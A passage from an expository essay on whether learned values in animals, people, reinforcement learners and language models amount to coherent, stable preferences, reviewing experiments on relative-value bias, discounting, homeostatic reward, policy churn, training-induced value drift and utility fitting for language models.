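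The eight starlings behaved much like this. When a coloured light indicated the context, their decisions to accept or reject keys came closer to the best policy. But they clearly preferred the 8-second key to the 13-second key only when the light was uninformative. Freidin and Kacelnik think that birds in the wild seldom face two prey at once, so the habit probably benefits them, although nobody had measured how often each kind of decision arises.

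On this explanation, the learned value of each key reflects how it compares with continuing to search in the same place. That is a sensible preference, but the test offers a different choice, between the two keys. Other species may retain even less information. *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options when comparing memories obtained in distinct settings* reports that bees making such comparisons recall only how each option ranked in its own setting, so a bee could value the best flower in a poor patch as highly as the best flower in a rich one.

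### Ten cents preferred to a euro

People show the effect even when the payoffs differ by a factor of ten. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) gave 60 people four pairs of abstract symbols. Symbols in the first pair won either €1 or nothing, and those in the second won either 10 cents or nothing. Symbols in the third pair lost either €1 or nothing, and those in the fourth lost either 10 cents or nothing. Within each pair, one symbol gave the better outcome 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time.

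Each pair appeared 20 times in a session. After two sessions, people chose between all 28 pairings of the latest eight symbols, four times each, without seeing any outcomes. They chose the symbol that paid 10 cents 75% of the time, worth 7.5 cents on average, in 71% of the trials in which it appeared. They chose the one that paid €1 25% of the time, worth 25 cents on average, in 41%. They also chose the 7.5-cent symbol more often when the two were paired directly. People chose a symbol that lost 2.5 cents on average more often than one that gained 2.5 cents, because the first had been the better of its pair and the second the worse.

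To explain this, Bavard and colleagues proposed that people learn from a mixture of two rewards. The absolute reward is the amount in euros. The relative reward is 1 for the better of the two possible outcomes in a pair and 0 for the worse, whatever the amounts, so losing nothing counts as 1 in a pair where the alternative is a loss. The learner then uses

mixed reward = w × relative reward + (1 − w) × absolute reward

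where w is between 0 and 1. With w at 0 the learner is the ordinary kind, and with w at 1 it ignores the amounts entirely.

For the symbol that wins 10 cents at 75%, the average relative reward is 0.75 and the average absolute reward is 0.075. Its learned value settles at

0.75w + 0.075(1 − w) = 0.075 + 0.675w

For the symbol that wins €1 at 25%, both averages are 0.25, so its value is 0.25 whatever w is. The order inverts when 0.075 + 0.675w exceeds 0.25, which means w is above about 0.26. When Bavard and colleagues fitted the model to the transfer choices, the average w was 0.50. It was 0.34 among 20 people who saw only the outcomes of the symbols they chose and 0.58 among 40 people who, in half of the pairs, also saw what the other symbol would have given, so both group averages were above the threshold.

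With w at 0.5, the eight symbols have these values:

| Symbol | Average payoff in euros | Average relative reward | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins €1 at 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wins 10 cents at 75% | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Loses 10 cents at 25% | −0.025 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Wins €1 at 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loses €1 at 25% | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Wins 10 cents at 25% | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
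| Loses 10 cents at 75% | −0.075 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Loses €1 at 75% | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the last column, a symbol that gains 25 cents on average ties with one that loses 25 cents. The column is still a complete and transitive ranking, so someone who chose by it would never contradict herself, but she would give up 17.5 cents on average every time she took the likely 10 cents over the unlikely euro. Tests of completeness and transitivity compare an agent's choices only with one another, so they can't detect that the whole ranking misstates what the agent would gain.

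Nobody in the experiment lost money this way, because the transfer choices paid nothing. The researchers told participants this and asked them to choose as if money were at stake.

As with the starlings, relative values helped in the original setting. The average payoffs of the two 10-cent symbols differ by only 5 cents, compared with 50 cents for the two €1 symbols, so a learner that uses absolute rewards finds the 10-cent pair much harder. Relative rewards make the pairs equally easy. People with a higher w did better on the 10-cent pairs during learning and worse in the transfer test. They were also more likely to have noticed that the symbols came in fixed pairs, which suggests that the effect isn't just due to inattention.

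### Is it just caution?

The symbol that won 10 cents was also the safer one, so perhaps people were avoiding risk. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, tested this with 561 people in 11 countries, including Argentina, India, Iran, Japan and Morocco. In the critical transfer choice, one symbol had paid 10 points 25% of the time, an average of 2.5, and had been the worse of its pair. The other had paid 1 point 75% of the time, an average of 0.75, and had been the better of its pair.

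After learning from experience, people chose the 10-point symbol only 33% of the time. When the same two options were presented as lotteries with the prizes and chances written out, the same people chose the 10-point lottery about 60% of the time, so caution can't explain most of the effect. In every country, people chose the learned 10-point symbol less than half the time. This rate didn't differ significantly between countries, although attitudes to the described lotteries did vary.

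The choice between written lotteries seems to be better evidence of what people preferred, at least on the judgement account, because they could see the relevant facts when they chose. A researcher who inferred preferences from the learned values would have got the typical person's ranking of these two options backwards.

### A comparison in the striatum

Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, looked in the brain for the source of such choices. In one experiment, 21 people learned about two pairs of symbols, one rewarded 60% and 10% of the time and the other 80% and 70%. After every choice, they saw the outcomes of both symbols. On the first transfer trial, they tended to choose the 60% symbol over the 80% one.

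The learning rule that fitted the first transfer choices best stores a single number for each pair, the expected difference D between the two rewards. Writing the rewards of the two symbols as r₁ and r₂, the update is

D ← D + α[(r₁ − r₂) − D]

D settles at 0.5 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second, so the 60% symbol has the larger advantage over the symbol it was originally paired with.

In another experiment, 24 people did a similar task in a brain scanner. Activity in the striatum rose when the chosen symbol paid off, fell when the rejected one did, and was lower when people already expected a large difference. The quantity in square brackets behaves the same way. Klein and colleagues found no region with the signals needed to update the absolute values of both symbols. The brain may still compute absolute values, since, as they point out, the scanner is slow and could miss brief signals.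 People in Bavard's experiment must have retained some information about amounts, or their average w would have been close to 1.

If people learn D, they learn something closer to a preference than an ordinary learned value is, because D compares two symbols. Someone with a D of 0.5 prefers the first symbol to the second but has no separate value for either. Using that 0.5 to measure how good the first symbol is in general would be a mistake, a bit like ranking tennis players by their winning margins without considering whom they played.

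### Range, success or repetition

Researchers disagree about what people actually learn in these experiments, and the answer affects whether their transfer choices reveal a preference.

One family of explanations is range normalisation, in which the learner rescales each reward by the lowest and highest rewards in its context:

rescaled reward = (reward − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A reward of 50 points is rescaled to 1 in a context where rewards range from 14 to 50, but to 0.5 where they range from 14 to 86. Rescaling changes only the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary for utilities, so it preserves preferences within a context, including those between gambles. But because each context has its own zero and unit, comparing rescaled values across contexts is like comparing two thermometer readings without knowing their scales. If people rescale completely, they learn preferences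 within each context but not between options from different contexts, even though they can still choose between those options by picking the higher rescaled value.

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose instead that people reward themselves for reaching a goal. Choosing the best available option brings an internal reward of 1, any other choice brings 0, and the learner combines this with the points or money received. For Bavard's 2018 experiment, this model is mathematically equivalent to the mixture of relative and absolute rewards. Molinaro and Collins therefore designed a task that separates the effect of the reward range from the effect of reaching the goal.

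They gave 50 people two sets of three symbols, each set with symbols worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. All three symbols in a set appeared together 20 times. In the first set, the 50-point symbol also appeared 20 times with only the 14-point symbol, so it was the best option on half of its 40 trials. In the second set, the 50-point symbol also appeared 20 times with only the 86-point symbol, so it was never the best option. Both sets had the same range, so range normalisation predicts no preference between the two 50-point symbols.

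When people later chose between the two middle symbols, they picked the first 76% of the time. They rated the first at about 56 points on average and the second at about 39, although both had given about 50. A second sample showed the same result. The preference also remained in a third version, in which Molinaro and Collins kept the unavailable symbol and its outcome on the screen. This version addressed the objection that people may have treated each pair as a separate context, in which case range normalisation would also favour the first symbol.

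If the goal account is correct, people wanted to choose correctly, and the values they learned were reasonable forecasts of success in the learning phase. The researchers would have mistaken the points for the whole reward. But past success is a poor guide once the alternatives change, and a person who wants to choose correctly now has no reason to favour a symbol just because it used to be the correct answer.

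Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, offer a simpler explanation. In their model, people learn absolute values in the ordinary way, but each choice also makes them more likely to choose the same option again, whatever it paid. The learner keeps a separate repetition score for each option, which moves towards 1 when the learner chooses the option and towards 0 when it chooses another option from the same group:

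score ← score + η(1 − score) if chosen

score ← score + η(0 − score) if not chosen

Here η (eta) is the rate at which the score changes. The learner then favours the option with the highest sum of learned value and score. After many trials, each option's score fluctuates around the share of trials on which the learner chose it.

This can produce Bavard's result without any relative reward. Suppose someone takes the better symbol of each pair 80% of the time. The symbol that wins 10 cents 75% of the time then has a total of about 0.075 + 0.8 = 0.875. The symbol that wins €1 25% of the time has 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, so the order reverses even though both learned values are exactly right.

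Wagner and colleagues fitted this model and its main rivals to 15 datasets, nine from new tasks and six already published, covering about 700 people. The datasets included Bavard's and Klein's experiments. The repetition model fitted best in 12 of the 15 and came second in the other three.

They also ran a more direct test. In earlier versions of the task, two symbols each paid off about 70% of the time. One was paired with a much worse symbol (the easier pair) and the other with a slightly worse one (the harder pair). People saw each pair 30 times, and 73% then preferred the symbol from the easier pair, as we would expect if they had learned relative values. In the new version, 49 people saw the harder pair 50 times and the easier pair 30 times, and only 29% preferred the symbol from the easier pair.

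The extra trials could matter because the score builds up slowly when η is small. If η is 0.05 and the score starts at 0, an option chosen every time has a score of 0.79 after 30 trials and 0.92 after 50. However, the new version also narrowed the gap in the easier pair from about 50 percentage points to 30, so the effect of relative value was weaker to begin with. People had also seen more outcomes from the harder pair and may have felt surer of its better symbol. Still, neither relative values nor the goal account readily explains a strong preference in the opposite direction.

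The repetition account fits Molinaro and Collins's result too, because people had more reason to choose the first middle symbol during learning. It doesn't explain the starling result, because the birds met each key equally often and one at a time, so they had no more practice at choosing C than B. The evidence from individuals is also less decisive than the count of datasets. In the first of the new datasets, the repetition model fitted 43% of people best and Klein's relative model fitted 44%. Klein and colleagues found no significant effect when they tested whether people preferred the symbols they had chosen more often, although Wagner and colleagues found one after pooling the data from many experiments. Most likely, repetition accounts for much of the effect in people, and some relative learning also happens.

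If repetition is the main cause, the learned values were sound and the distortion arose when people chose. Their choices would then be poor evidence of the values they had learned, as with the rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. But repetition seems to affect judgement as well as action. When Wagner and colleagues asked participants to rate the symbols afterwards, participants gave higher ratings to those they had chosen more often, even among symbols with equal payoffs (correlation 0.43). By then, many of them probably did prefer the familiar symbol on both the dispositional and judgement accounts, partly because they had chosen it repeatedly and not because it paid more.

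### Training that makes values travel

Whatever the mechanism, the way people learn affects how well their values transfer. Solomyak, Sharp and Eldar (2022), in *Training diversity promotes absolute-value-guided choice*, had 27 people learn about pictures on a phone app, in two sessions a day for ten days. Each picture had a fixed chance of yielding a coin. People learned three pictures at a time in some conditions and six at a time in others.

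After people learned about three pictures at a time, their accuracy was 7 percentage points lower on new pairings than on familiar ones. After they learned about six at a time, it was about 1 point lower, not a significant drop. When two pictures had been rewarded about equally often, people trained on three at a time chose the one that had ranked higher in its original group 63% of the time, compared with 49% for people trained on six. The bias had therefore disappeared with six at a time, although the difference between the two conditions just missed significance (p = 0.06). A more detailed analysis that allowed for how often people had chosen each picture also found that the outcomes of other pictures mattered less after the more varied training.

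Pairing a picture with different pictures helped people handle new pairings when the variety came within a session, but made no clear difference when it came across separate sessions. Solomyak and colleagues suggest that learning about many options at once makes it clearer that an option's payoff doesn't depend on what it is paired with, and makes absolute values more useful because more new combinations might come up. If so, a learned value is more likely to match a preference across contexts when the learner had reason to expect new combinations.

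### The same bias in language models

In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), William Hayes, Nicolas Yax and Stefano Palminteri had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 choose repeatedly between pairs of options to earn as much as possible, with the options and outcomes described in text. Like people, both models favoured options that had done relatively well in their original pairs over options with higher absolute payoffs.

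Every prompt included the full record of earlier outcomes, so forgetting can't explain the bias. Asking the models to estimate each option's expected payoff before choosing eliminated the bias, whereas making comparisons between outcomes more explicit strengthened it. The models could therefore rank the options correctly from the record, but did so reliably only when asked for the estimates. The starlings also chose by relative standing despite having accurate information about the delays.

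In a follow-up with more tasks and models, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), the same researchers found that explicit comparisons improved choices within the original sets but worsened them in new combinations. They also found signs of relative values in the internal activity of a model trained only to predict text, so the bias doesn't seem to come only from later training that teaches models to be helpful. These models are several generations old by late 2026, and current ones may well behave differently.

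## Stability over time: when a changed value is a changed preference

Temporal stability requires a ranking to stay the same as time passes, but learned values are supposed to change, because that is how an agent corrects its mistakes. Whether a change violates the condition depends on why the value changed. There are four main reasons:

- New evidence: the estimate moves closer to the reward that the option really brings.
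- Bodily state: hunger, thirst or a lack of salt alters what an outcome is worth to the animal.
- Delay: a reward comes closer, and its weight relative to later rewards changes.
- Further training: an update for one situation disturbs values that were already right in another.

### New evidence

Suppose an agent has learned that lever A brings juice on 70% of pulls and lever B on 40%. Lever A then develops a fault and brings juice on only 20% of pulls. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's learned value falls from 0.7 to below 0.4 after about nine pulls, and the agent switches to B. The agent wants juice as much as it did before the fault. Its preference between the levers has changed, at least on the dispositional account, but only because it has learned that A now brings juice less often.

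Some changes that follow new outcomes aren't corrections. With a learning rate of 0.5, one unlucky pull takes a lever from 0.7 to 0.35, which puts it below a rival worth 0.6 even if neither lever has changed. A lower learning rate prevents most of these swings, but it also makes the agent slow to notice a real fault. Diederen and Fletcher describe a compromise in which the learning rate depends on the size of recent errors:

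new rate = k × |last error| + (1 − k) × old rate

With k at 0.3 and an old learning rate of 0.1, an error of 0.9 raises the rate to 0.34, while an error of 0.05 lowers it to 0.085. This works well if outcomes are dependable. But a lever that gives a reward on 70% of pulls produces an average error of about 0.42 however long the agent uses it, so the rate stays high and the value keeps fluctuating.

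### The salt experiment

A change in the body can alter an animal's response to a cue before the animal has any new experience of what the cue predicts. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed this with 12 rats. One lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a squirt of salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, entered the rat's mouth through a tube. A second lever predicted sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The rats didn't have to press the levers. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

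The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day the researchers presented the levers again, at first without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it within seconds. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. Later that day the rats tasted the salt solution and mostly seemed to like it, but this didn't make the lever more attractive. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever repelled them again, though less strongly than before the injections, even though they hadn't tasted such a strong solution since the test day.

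A single stored value can't produce this result, for the same reason that it can't adjust to devalued pellets. Suppose a salty squirt has a reward of −1, so that after training the lever has a value of about −1. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that this value would still have been negative when the lever reappeared. Seeing the lever repeatedly without salt would have moved the value towards zero but not above it. It could have become positive only if the rat had tasted salt in its new state.

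Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats remembered which taste the lever predicted and re-evaluated that taste. Ordinary planning would not have been enough, because the rats had only unpleasant memories of such strong salt, so the new evaluation had to come from the body's current state. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived. A cue can therefore become attractive before the rat will work for the outcome it predicts.

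Stored values can explain the result if the animal keeps a separate value for each type of reward, as in the *Reward Bases* model. During training, the model learns that one unit of salt follows the lever. If the weight on salt is −1 in normal conditions and +1 when the body lacks sodium, the lever's value switches from −1 to +1 without further learning. This requires a built-in category for salt, which is plausible for a nutrient that animals need but less so for most things people want.

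Dopamine responses can also adjust without relearning. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* that feeding rats until they were full quickly reduced the dopamine released in response to a food cue, before the rats had experienced the cue and the food together again.

### Reward as a return to balance

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin's model in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* gives a formula for how the body's state determines reward. The body regulates quantities such as glucose and temperature, each of which has a set point. An animal's drive, D, measures how far its internal state, H, is from these set points:

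D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of quantity i and h*ᵢ is its set point, while n and m control how steeply the drive rises with distance. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If sodium is the only variable, with a set point of 10, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the distance from 10. For a rat at 10, a squirt that adds 3 units raises the drive from 0 to 9, so the reward is −9. For a depleted rat at 5, the same squirt lowers the drive from 25 to 4, so the reward is 21.

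We can count a salty squirt for a sodium-depleted rat as a separate option from the same squirt for a rat with normal sodium levels, just as we can separate lamb for a hungry diner from lamb for a full one. The rat may then have always been disposed to want the squirt when depleted, but never had occasion to show it. This description is supported by the formula, which is the same before and after the injection. It is also supported by the fact that the lever lost some of its appeal when sodium levels recovered, much as the decoy's apparent effect disappeared when the starlings' food was equalised.

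One objection to the model is that animals don't always learn to do what reduces their needs. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the animal estimates an outcome's effect on its body from taste and other sensations, and calculates reward from that estimate. This would also explain why animals work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. An animal might therefore lose interest in saccharin because it is full or because it has learned that saccharin doesn't nourish it, and only the second change reflects new evidence about saccharin.

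Hunger may also speed up learning, which could explain why starlings later preferred a key they had learned about while hungry. A version of the *Reward Bases* model multiplies each prediction error by the strength of the matching drive. If a cue predicts one unit of food and the basic learning rate is 0.5, its stored value after five pairings is 0.97 when the drive is 1 but only 0.41 when the drive is 0.2. In this model, the difference comes from incomplete learning, so it should disappear with enough further trials, whereas a lasting change of taste would remain.

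The homeostatic model also gives animals a reason to discount later rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any route add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so a dangerous detour doesn't lower the total. Suppose drive is the squared distance from the set point, and an animal starts 4 units away, with a drive of 16. It can go straight to the set point for a reward of 16, or first move to a distance of 10, for a reward of −84, and then return for a reward of 100. Both routes total 16. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is still worth 16, but the detour is worth −84 + 90 = 6.

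### Delay and changes of mind

Discounting gives less weight to later rewards, but that doesn't necessarily make an agent change its mind as time passes. It depends on how the weight falls with delay. In one common form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A after a delay of D days has the value

V = A / (1 + D)

Consider a choice between 10 units and 15 units a day later:

| When the 10 units arrive | Value of 10 units | Value of 15 units a day later | Choice |
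|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 7.5 | 10 units |
| Tomorrow | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| In ten days | 0.91 | 1.25 | 15 units |

On 1 March, someone who discounts like this prefers 15 units on 12 March to 10 units on 11 March. On 11 March, she takes the 10 units instead. She has learned nothing about the rewards and need not be hungrier or poorer than before. This reversal violates temporal stability. Calling "15 units tomorrow" a new option would only hide the violation, just as counting the menu as part of each lever hid the cycle.

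With exponential discounting, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, the value is Aγᴰ. The ratio between the values of the later and earlier rewards is then

15γᴰ⁺¹ / 10γᴰ = 1.5γ

D cancels out, so the ranking is the same on every day before the first reward arrives. With γ = 0.9, the ratio is 1.35 and the agent always plans to wait. With γ = 0.6, the ratio is 0.9 and the agent never does.

If the weight on a reward depends only on the length of the delay, only exponential discounting rules out reversals for rewards of every size. But *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that an agent can be consistent even if its discount factor varies with its state and action. One of the paper's axioms, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its plans the same way before and after taking the first step. A varying factor can satisfy this. For example, suppose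 the factor is 0.6 for the step from 11 to 12 March and 0.9 for every other day. On 11 March, the 15 units due the next day are worth 9, so the agent prefers the 10 units available that day. On any earlier date, it multiplies both values by the same factors, so the ranking doesn't change.

Experimenters have found reversals in both animals and people. Leonard Green and colleagues reported in 1981 that pigeons chose a small amount of food over a larger, later amount when the wait for the small one was short, but switched to the larger one when both were delayed further. In a 1995 study by Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein, 34 of the 36 participants switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both got shorter. The 2019 paper also cites a review which concluded that the standard model of discounted utility "has little empirical support" as a description of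 human behaviour.

Comparing different delays in a single session can't show that someone will change her mind later. Suppose she is choosing between 10 units and 15 units a day later. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the person offering the rewards is unreliable, in which case the offer has a 50% chance of lapsing each day, and a 20% chance that the offer is safe. The chance that it survives until tomorrow is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, so 15 units tomorrow are worth 9 and she takes 10 today. The chance that it survives is about 0.2 for both ten and eleven days, so she prefers 15 units in eleven days to 10 units in ten. Her answers look hyperbolic. But if the offer still stands after ten days, it is almost certainly reliable, so she will keep waiting for the 15, whereas a hyperbolic discounter will switch to the 10. To tell the two apart, researchers have to ask again after the ten days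 have passed.

### Changes caused by training

An artificial agent's ranking can change during training even if the rewards and delays stay the same. In a table of values, an update to one state leaves the others alone. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so an update based on one state also affects others. If Δθ is the change in the weights, the value f(x) of a state x outside the current batch changes by roughly

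f_new(x) − f_old(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δθ

where ∇f(x) describes how sensitive the value is to each weight. Suppose the network values moving left at 0.52 and moving right at 0.50. If an update for some other state lowers the value of left by 0.03, the agent will now go right, although it has learned nothing about either move.

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the highest-valued action changes in agents learning to play Atari games. In a typical run of DQN, an early deep reinforcement learner, a single update changed that action in about 10% of states. Over ten million updates, this adds up to about a million changes per state. When the researchers asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, even when the agent's performance had stopped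 improving, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states.

Churn remained high when Schaul and colleagues kept the training data fixed, and when they trained on actual returns instead of the network's own changing estimates. It dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. A method that widened the gap between the best action and the next best also reduced churn, so many of the changes probably involve actions with similar values. Churn can be useful because it makes the agent try different actions. In many games, the agents learned well without deliberate random exploration, but often failed when the researchers also removed much of the churn from their behaviour.

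On a strict dispositional reading, a DQN agent changes its preferences millions of times. It seems better to treat these changes like the trial-to-trial variation in animals' choices and compare many saved copies. If 95 of 100 recent copies go left in a given state, the agent has a fairly settled preference for left. If only 52 do, it has hardly any preference, even though each copy consistently picks one direction. When training stops, the last copy's ranking becomes permanent, even if the next update would have reversed it.

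Later work treats churn mostly as a problem. According to *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), changes in values and changes in policy reinforce each other during training. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, found that churn gets worse as agents learn a series of tasks and lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. The network's responses to different inputs become more closely linked, so each update disturbs more of them. Penalising changes in responses to inputs outside the current batch helped the agents keep learning and outperformed related methods in most of the 24 environments tested.

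An agent that has lost plasticity may keep its ranking simply because it can no longer respond to evidence, so a stable ranking isn't always a good sign. Fixing plasticity loss doesn't guarantee stable values either. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on simulated control tasks with added noise. In the hardest settings, agents failed mainly because temporal-difference learning was unstable, not because they gradually lost plasticity.

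Training can change language models in more lasting ways. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at successive stages of training. They used another model to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came early, during fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses. Training a small Llama 3 model on real chatbot conversations raised its probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on synthetic instructions made it more supportive instead. The models largely picked up the stance of their examples, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions.

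Further training on pairs of better and worse responses usually had less effect, mainly because the two responses in a pair tended to take the same stance. On climate change, though, support rose by 0.20 with one algorithm and by 0.27 with another. When Bhatia and colleagues created pairs with opposite stances and marked the supportive one as better, the algorithm DPO raised support on immigration by 0.53. Another algorithm, PPO, left support unchanged, probably because PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. In that case the model's stability came from the training method and is weak evidence of how firmly the model held its stance.

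Training can also change behaviour that the reward doesn't constrain. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes how this happens to the reasoning that language models write before answering. If only the final answer earns a reward, nothing keeps the reasoning close to ordinary language, and the model may start using words to mean something different. Similarly, if two outcomes earn equal reward, further training could change which one an agent tends to choose without affecting its score.

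### Preferences formed by choosing

An agent's past choices may create its preferences as well as follow from them. *Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) proposes a model with no stored utilities. The agent remembers which options were available in each context and whether it found them acceptable. It can find an option acceptable without thinking it better than the alternatives, since it may have taken it just because it was closest.

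When the agent faces a new menu, it judges from the options on it which past contexts are relevant. If every option was equally common in every context, the desirability of option x is

desirability(x) = Σ p(acceptable | x, context) × p(context | menu)

where the sum covers all remembered contexts. Suppose someone has found soup acceptable 90% of the time in her office canteen and 30% of the time in a café, and salad 50% and 80% of the time. If today's menu looks 80% likely to be a canteen menu, soup scores 0.78 and salad 0.56. If it looks 80% likely to be a café menu, soup scores 0.42 and salad 0.74. Her ranking changes with the menu although her memories are the same. It can also change over time, because each choice adds to the record. An option she first took for no particular reason can become one she prefers.

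*Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* suggests how a choice might change later preferences in a learner that stores values. In the model that best fitted people's choices, deciding between two cues brings their outcomes to mind. This strengthens the chosen cue's link to its outcome and weakens the other cue's link, as if the person had experienced prediction errors. If both cues start at 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.1, one choice could move the chosen cue to 0.64 and the other to 0.54, turning a tie into a preference without any new reward.

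Researchers can easily overestimate how much choosing an option changes a person's preference for it. If someone's ratings of two pictures are noisy, her choice between them gives extra information about which she already liked more, so her later ratings will tend to agree with the choice even if choosing changed nothing. A better experiment would randomly assign which option each person takes and test whether she favours it afterwards. Wagner and colleagues came close to this by varying how often people saw each pair of symbols, and found that people preferred symbols they had chosen more often. Relying on past choices can still be reasonable for someone who had good reasons for them but has since forgotten what they were.

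### A test for new information and new preferences

To find out why an agent's ranking has changed, we first rule out the simpler causes. We should compare outcomes with the same dates, return the agent to its earlier bodily state, and average over several copies if it is still training. If the ranking still differs, we can combine the agent's new beliefs with its old evaluations of outcomes. If this produces the new ranking, the new beliefs are enough to explain the change. If it produces the old ranking, the agent's preferences between outcomes have changed.

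Suppose a planner originally values a day at the beach at 1 and a day in town at 0.7. It thinks the train to the beach has a 90% chance of running, and a cancelled train is worth 0, so it chooses the beach. Later it chooses the town, for one of these reasons:

| What changed | New beliefs with old evaluations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a train fell to 50% | Beach 0.5, town 0.7: town | New information |
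| The value of the beach fell to 0.6 | Beach 0.9, town 0.7: beach | New preference |
| Both | Beach 0.5, town 0.7: town | Either change was enough |

A researcher can run this test directly on an artificial planner by saving a copy and replacing only its beliefs. To test a person, the researcher could ask her in advance what she would choose if the train ran only half the time. If she later learns that it does and chooses as she said, we need not suppose that her preferences have changed. The hyperbolic discounter fails this test because her choice changes between 1 March and 11 March while her beliefs about the two dated rewards stay the same.

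When both the beliefs and the evaluations have changed, as in the last row, there may be no single explanation. Changes in a model-free learner are even harder to classify, because it stores only the combined value. If its value for a lever fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the fall would look the same whether juice had become half as likely or half as rewarding. The test also gives no answer on Srivastava and Schrater's account, where a person's preferences come directly from her record of past choices and she has no separate evaluations to hold fixed. Evidentialism has the opposite problem, because it treats evaluations of outcomes as estimates of a fixed target, so almost any change in them could count as new information.

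Some experiences both provide information and change preferences. A man who dislikes opera might go every week for a year and end up loving it. He may have discovered something he would always have enjoyed, or the year may have changed his taste. We can't ask his earlier self to choose with the same information, because he could get it only by spending the year at the opera. If he had asked an AI assistant at the start to keep opera off his schedule, it would be unclear whether the assistant should follow his earlier preference or his later one.

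## Whether language models have coherent preferences

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly by reinforcement. A model first learns to predict text. It then writes answers, receives rewards for them, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Some training algorithms estimate values, but the finished model is a rule for producing text, with no table of learned values for researchers to look up. Researchers therefore study its preferences as decision theorists do, by asking it to choose between described outcomes and looking for numbers that fit its answers.

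### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

Much of the recent work responds to an experiment in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. A model could answer only "A" or "B". Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the researchers used a selection, favouring pairs of outcomes that the model seemed to value about equally. They asked about each selected pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

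They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. Outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), and in each choice the outcome with the higher draw wins. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²])

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, x wins about 76% of the time. Halving the standard deviations raises this to 92%. A computer searches for the means and standard deviations that best match the recorded choices. If a good match exists, a single ranking plus some noise describes the answers well.

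The match improved steadily with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a broad exam. When they sampled sets of three outcomes, the largest models' choices formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. More capable models also assigned lotteries a utility closer to the average utility of their outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

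A hypothetical choice, such as one about a kayak, has no consequences for the model, so it might not predict what the model does. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models carry out whatever they chose, such as answering one of two questions or starting one of two pieces of professional work. Here too, the more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. For the professional work, though, the trend was weak when models that strongly favoured options in one position on the page were excluded. This is decent evidence that the choices reflect real preferences, at least on the dispositional account of preference, which Wang and colleagues adopt.

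### Is a decisive model complete?

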